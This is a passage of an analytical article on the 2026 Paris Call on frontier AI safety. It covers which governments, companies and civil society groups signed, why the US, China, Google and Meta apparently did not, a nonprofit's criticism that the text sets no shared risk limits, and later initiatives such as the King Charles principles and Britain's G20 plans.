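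Newspapers mostly used the first list. Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* took the names from Canada. In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) still counted six countries and ten companies on Tuesday evening, more than nine hours after the Dutch list came out. As a result, Britain's signature went largely unnoticed, although its refusal in February 2025 should have made it news.

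Sakana AI's disappearance is harder to explain. The Japanese company was on the earlier list but is missing from the later one, where Japan's name first appears. The two changes may be connected, or a Dutch official may have left the company out by mistake. Neither Sakana AI nor France seems to have commented.

The four civil society groups may never have counted as full signatories. Canada's opening sentence describes the text as signed by heads of state and government and by chief executives, and the groups are listed afterwards under a separate heading. Stanciuc describes LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's research organisation, as supporting the text, while Anadolu Agency counts all four groups among those that signed. The Dutch list counts only the governments and companies as signatories.

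All of the first six governments except France had already signed the September call, so Macron began with members of a group that Finland and Norway had assembled. Most of that group did not follow him. Germany, Spain and Denmark were among the twenty countries that signed in September, but they are not on the Dutch list, and neither is the European Commission, whose president also signed in September.

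France, Britain and Japan had all been conspicuously absent in September. Britain hoped to broker its own agreement and may have found the Paris text easier to accept because it included no institution or thresholds, which left those subjects open for a British agreement. On the evening of the meeting, Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported that Britain wanted to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027.

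Among the companies, Anthropic and OpenAI build some of the most capable models in the world. Synthesia makes video avatars, Black Forest Labs makes image generators, and Hugging Face mainly hosts other people's models. Promises about frontier models require little of these last three. They apply more directly to Mistral, Microsoft and Cohere, which had all signed the Seoul commitments. At the last count, Mistral had still not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul.

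### Bessent takes part, and the United States does not sign

The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions, but the United States is on neither list. Stanciuc reports no explanation from him or from Washington for the missing signature. When the United States refused the Paris statement in 2025, observers could at least interpret the speech Vice President JD Vance had given beforehand, but Bessent left nothing comparable.

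His office may partly explain why he was there, since the G7 leaders at Evian had asked their finance ministers to discuss frontier AI. Sending him let the United States hear what its allies and its own companies were planning without obliging him to accept any wording. American officials had attended the UN meetings in Geneva and New York on similar terms.

The American refusal is consistent with Washington's repeated rejection of global governance for AI. The Paris Call mentions "loss of control", official oversight and a possible international mechanism, and an American official could object to all three on those grounds. But the administration did not object to international AI texts as such. A week later it signed the San Francisco Declaration on safeguarding sensitive AI technology, together with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United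 Arab Emirates. Britain and Japan also signed the Paris Call. The declaration's aim, according to *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026), was to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of such technology. It keeps American technology away from rivals, whereas the Paris Call would put the makers of that technology under closer supervision.

Macron's account obscured the American position. He wrote on X that he had obtained commitments "from everyone" on three priorities, including independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* repeated that participants had agreed on these. But at least one participant had committed to nothing in writing, and the developers had promised to support independent evaluation only where appropriate.

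China, Google and Meta did not sign either, and Stanciuc gives no reason from any of them. It is unclear whether France invited China. China's statement in Shanghai had addressed some of the same issues, so it probably found the general subject acceptable. Google and Meta had signed the Seoul commitments. The administration's attitude may have deterred them, but Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are also American and signed. Google and Meta may each have disliked a particular clause, or decided that a text the US government had not signed was not worth signing.

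### The complaint about risk limits

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a nonprofit, told reporters that the Paris Call was too weak to be effective. The signatories set no shared risk limits, the levels of danger at which every company would have to stop. Governments have put off setting such limits since ministers first raised the idea at the Seoul summit in 2024.

CeSIA had wanted something much stronger. In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), dated 24 September, it joined two other groups in urging governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. The Paris signatories do not mention recursive self-improvement. Their closest commitment is to have shutdown mechanisms during training and internal use, where it would take place.

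Neither the French government nor any signatory seems to have published a reply to CeSIA. A defender of the text could argue that shared limits require shared measurements first. Companies that test for different things in different ways cannot tell whether two models have exceeded the same limit, and the first commitment is meant to fix that. This order is reasonable, but it would be more convincing with a date attached, because companies can keep training new models while the framework is under discussion.

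Safety campaigners' reactions varied. Canada's list of supporters includes AI Safety Connect, which had published the September statement with CeSIA, and Bengio's LawZero. The Paris Call does not include the licensing that Bengio had requested in September, but his organisation evidently thought a weak text was worth backing, perhaps as a first step.

### From Shenzhen to Manchester

In Shenzhen, China, ten days after the Paris meeting, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set out opposing views on AI governance. Euronews' *Trump rejette une régulation mondiale de l’IA* (2026) reported on 19 November that Trump rejected global regulation because he feared it would hold back innovation. Xi wanted cooperation on safety and said the technology should stay under human control. Their officials had taken the same positions all year, but the positions carry more weight coming from the presidents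 themselves. Trump's remarks make it unlikely that his government will join the Paris Call later. Xi's remarks are compatible with most of the Call, which suggests that China's absence had more to do with who wrote the text than with its main subject.

European ministers, by contrast, wanted Europe to lead efforts to keep advanced AI systems under control, according to BriefTea's *EU ministers demand global AI safety pact after Anthropic warning* of 1 December, which summarised a Politico report. Only three of the EU's 27 members, Finland, France and the Netherlands, were on the Dutch list of Paris signatories. The others could have supported a global text by signing the Paris call three weeks earlier, although a minister might reasonably want something stronger.

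On 4 December, King Charles III and a group of technology leaders presented ten principles for the responsible development of AI. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) says that they grew out of confidential discussions between companies, officials and academics, which began at a meeting in Scotland in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that brings together leaders from Europe and the United States, published the principles, which no government had to approve. Under the principles, people must keep control of AI at all times, and the technology must be "safe, honest and transparent by design". They also refer to "potential existential risks".

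Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic sent representatives to the event. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the principles an "important initiative" and said that safety and security research needed ten times more money and talent. Google had not signed the Paris Call the month before. Hassabis's praise suggests that Google's leaders did not object to talking about extreme risks, though he may have had no say in the earlier decision. Supporting a charity's general principles also commits a company to less than promising to build shutdown mechanisms. The king hoped for "more rapid and practical implementation".

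Britain has the most ambitious plan. It takes over the G20 presidency in January, and ABC News reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to negotiate a global agreement on AI for leaders to ratify at their summit in Manchester. Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that AI had reached a "tipping point" and could cause "significant harm" if developers and governments did not act quickly.

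The G20 usually decides by consensus, so Burnham will have a harder task than Macron, who could publish his text with whoever agreed to it. The G20's members include the United States, China, Russia and India, none of which is on the Dutch list. For a consensus text, Burnham needs wording that Trump can accept, which on this year's evidence means leaving out any global regulator. Alternatively, he could put the stronger language in a separate text for willing members or issue it in Britain's own name. He has not said which he would choose.

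Switzerland is due to host the next of the main AI summits in Geneva in 2027, and no draft declaration for it appears to be public yet.
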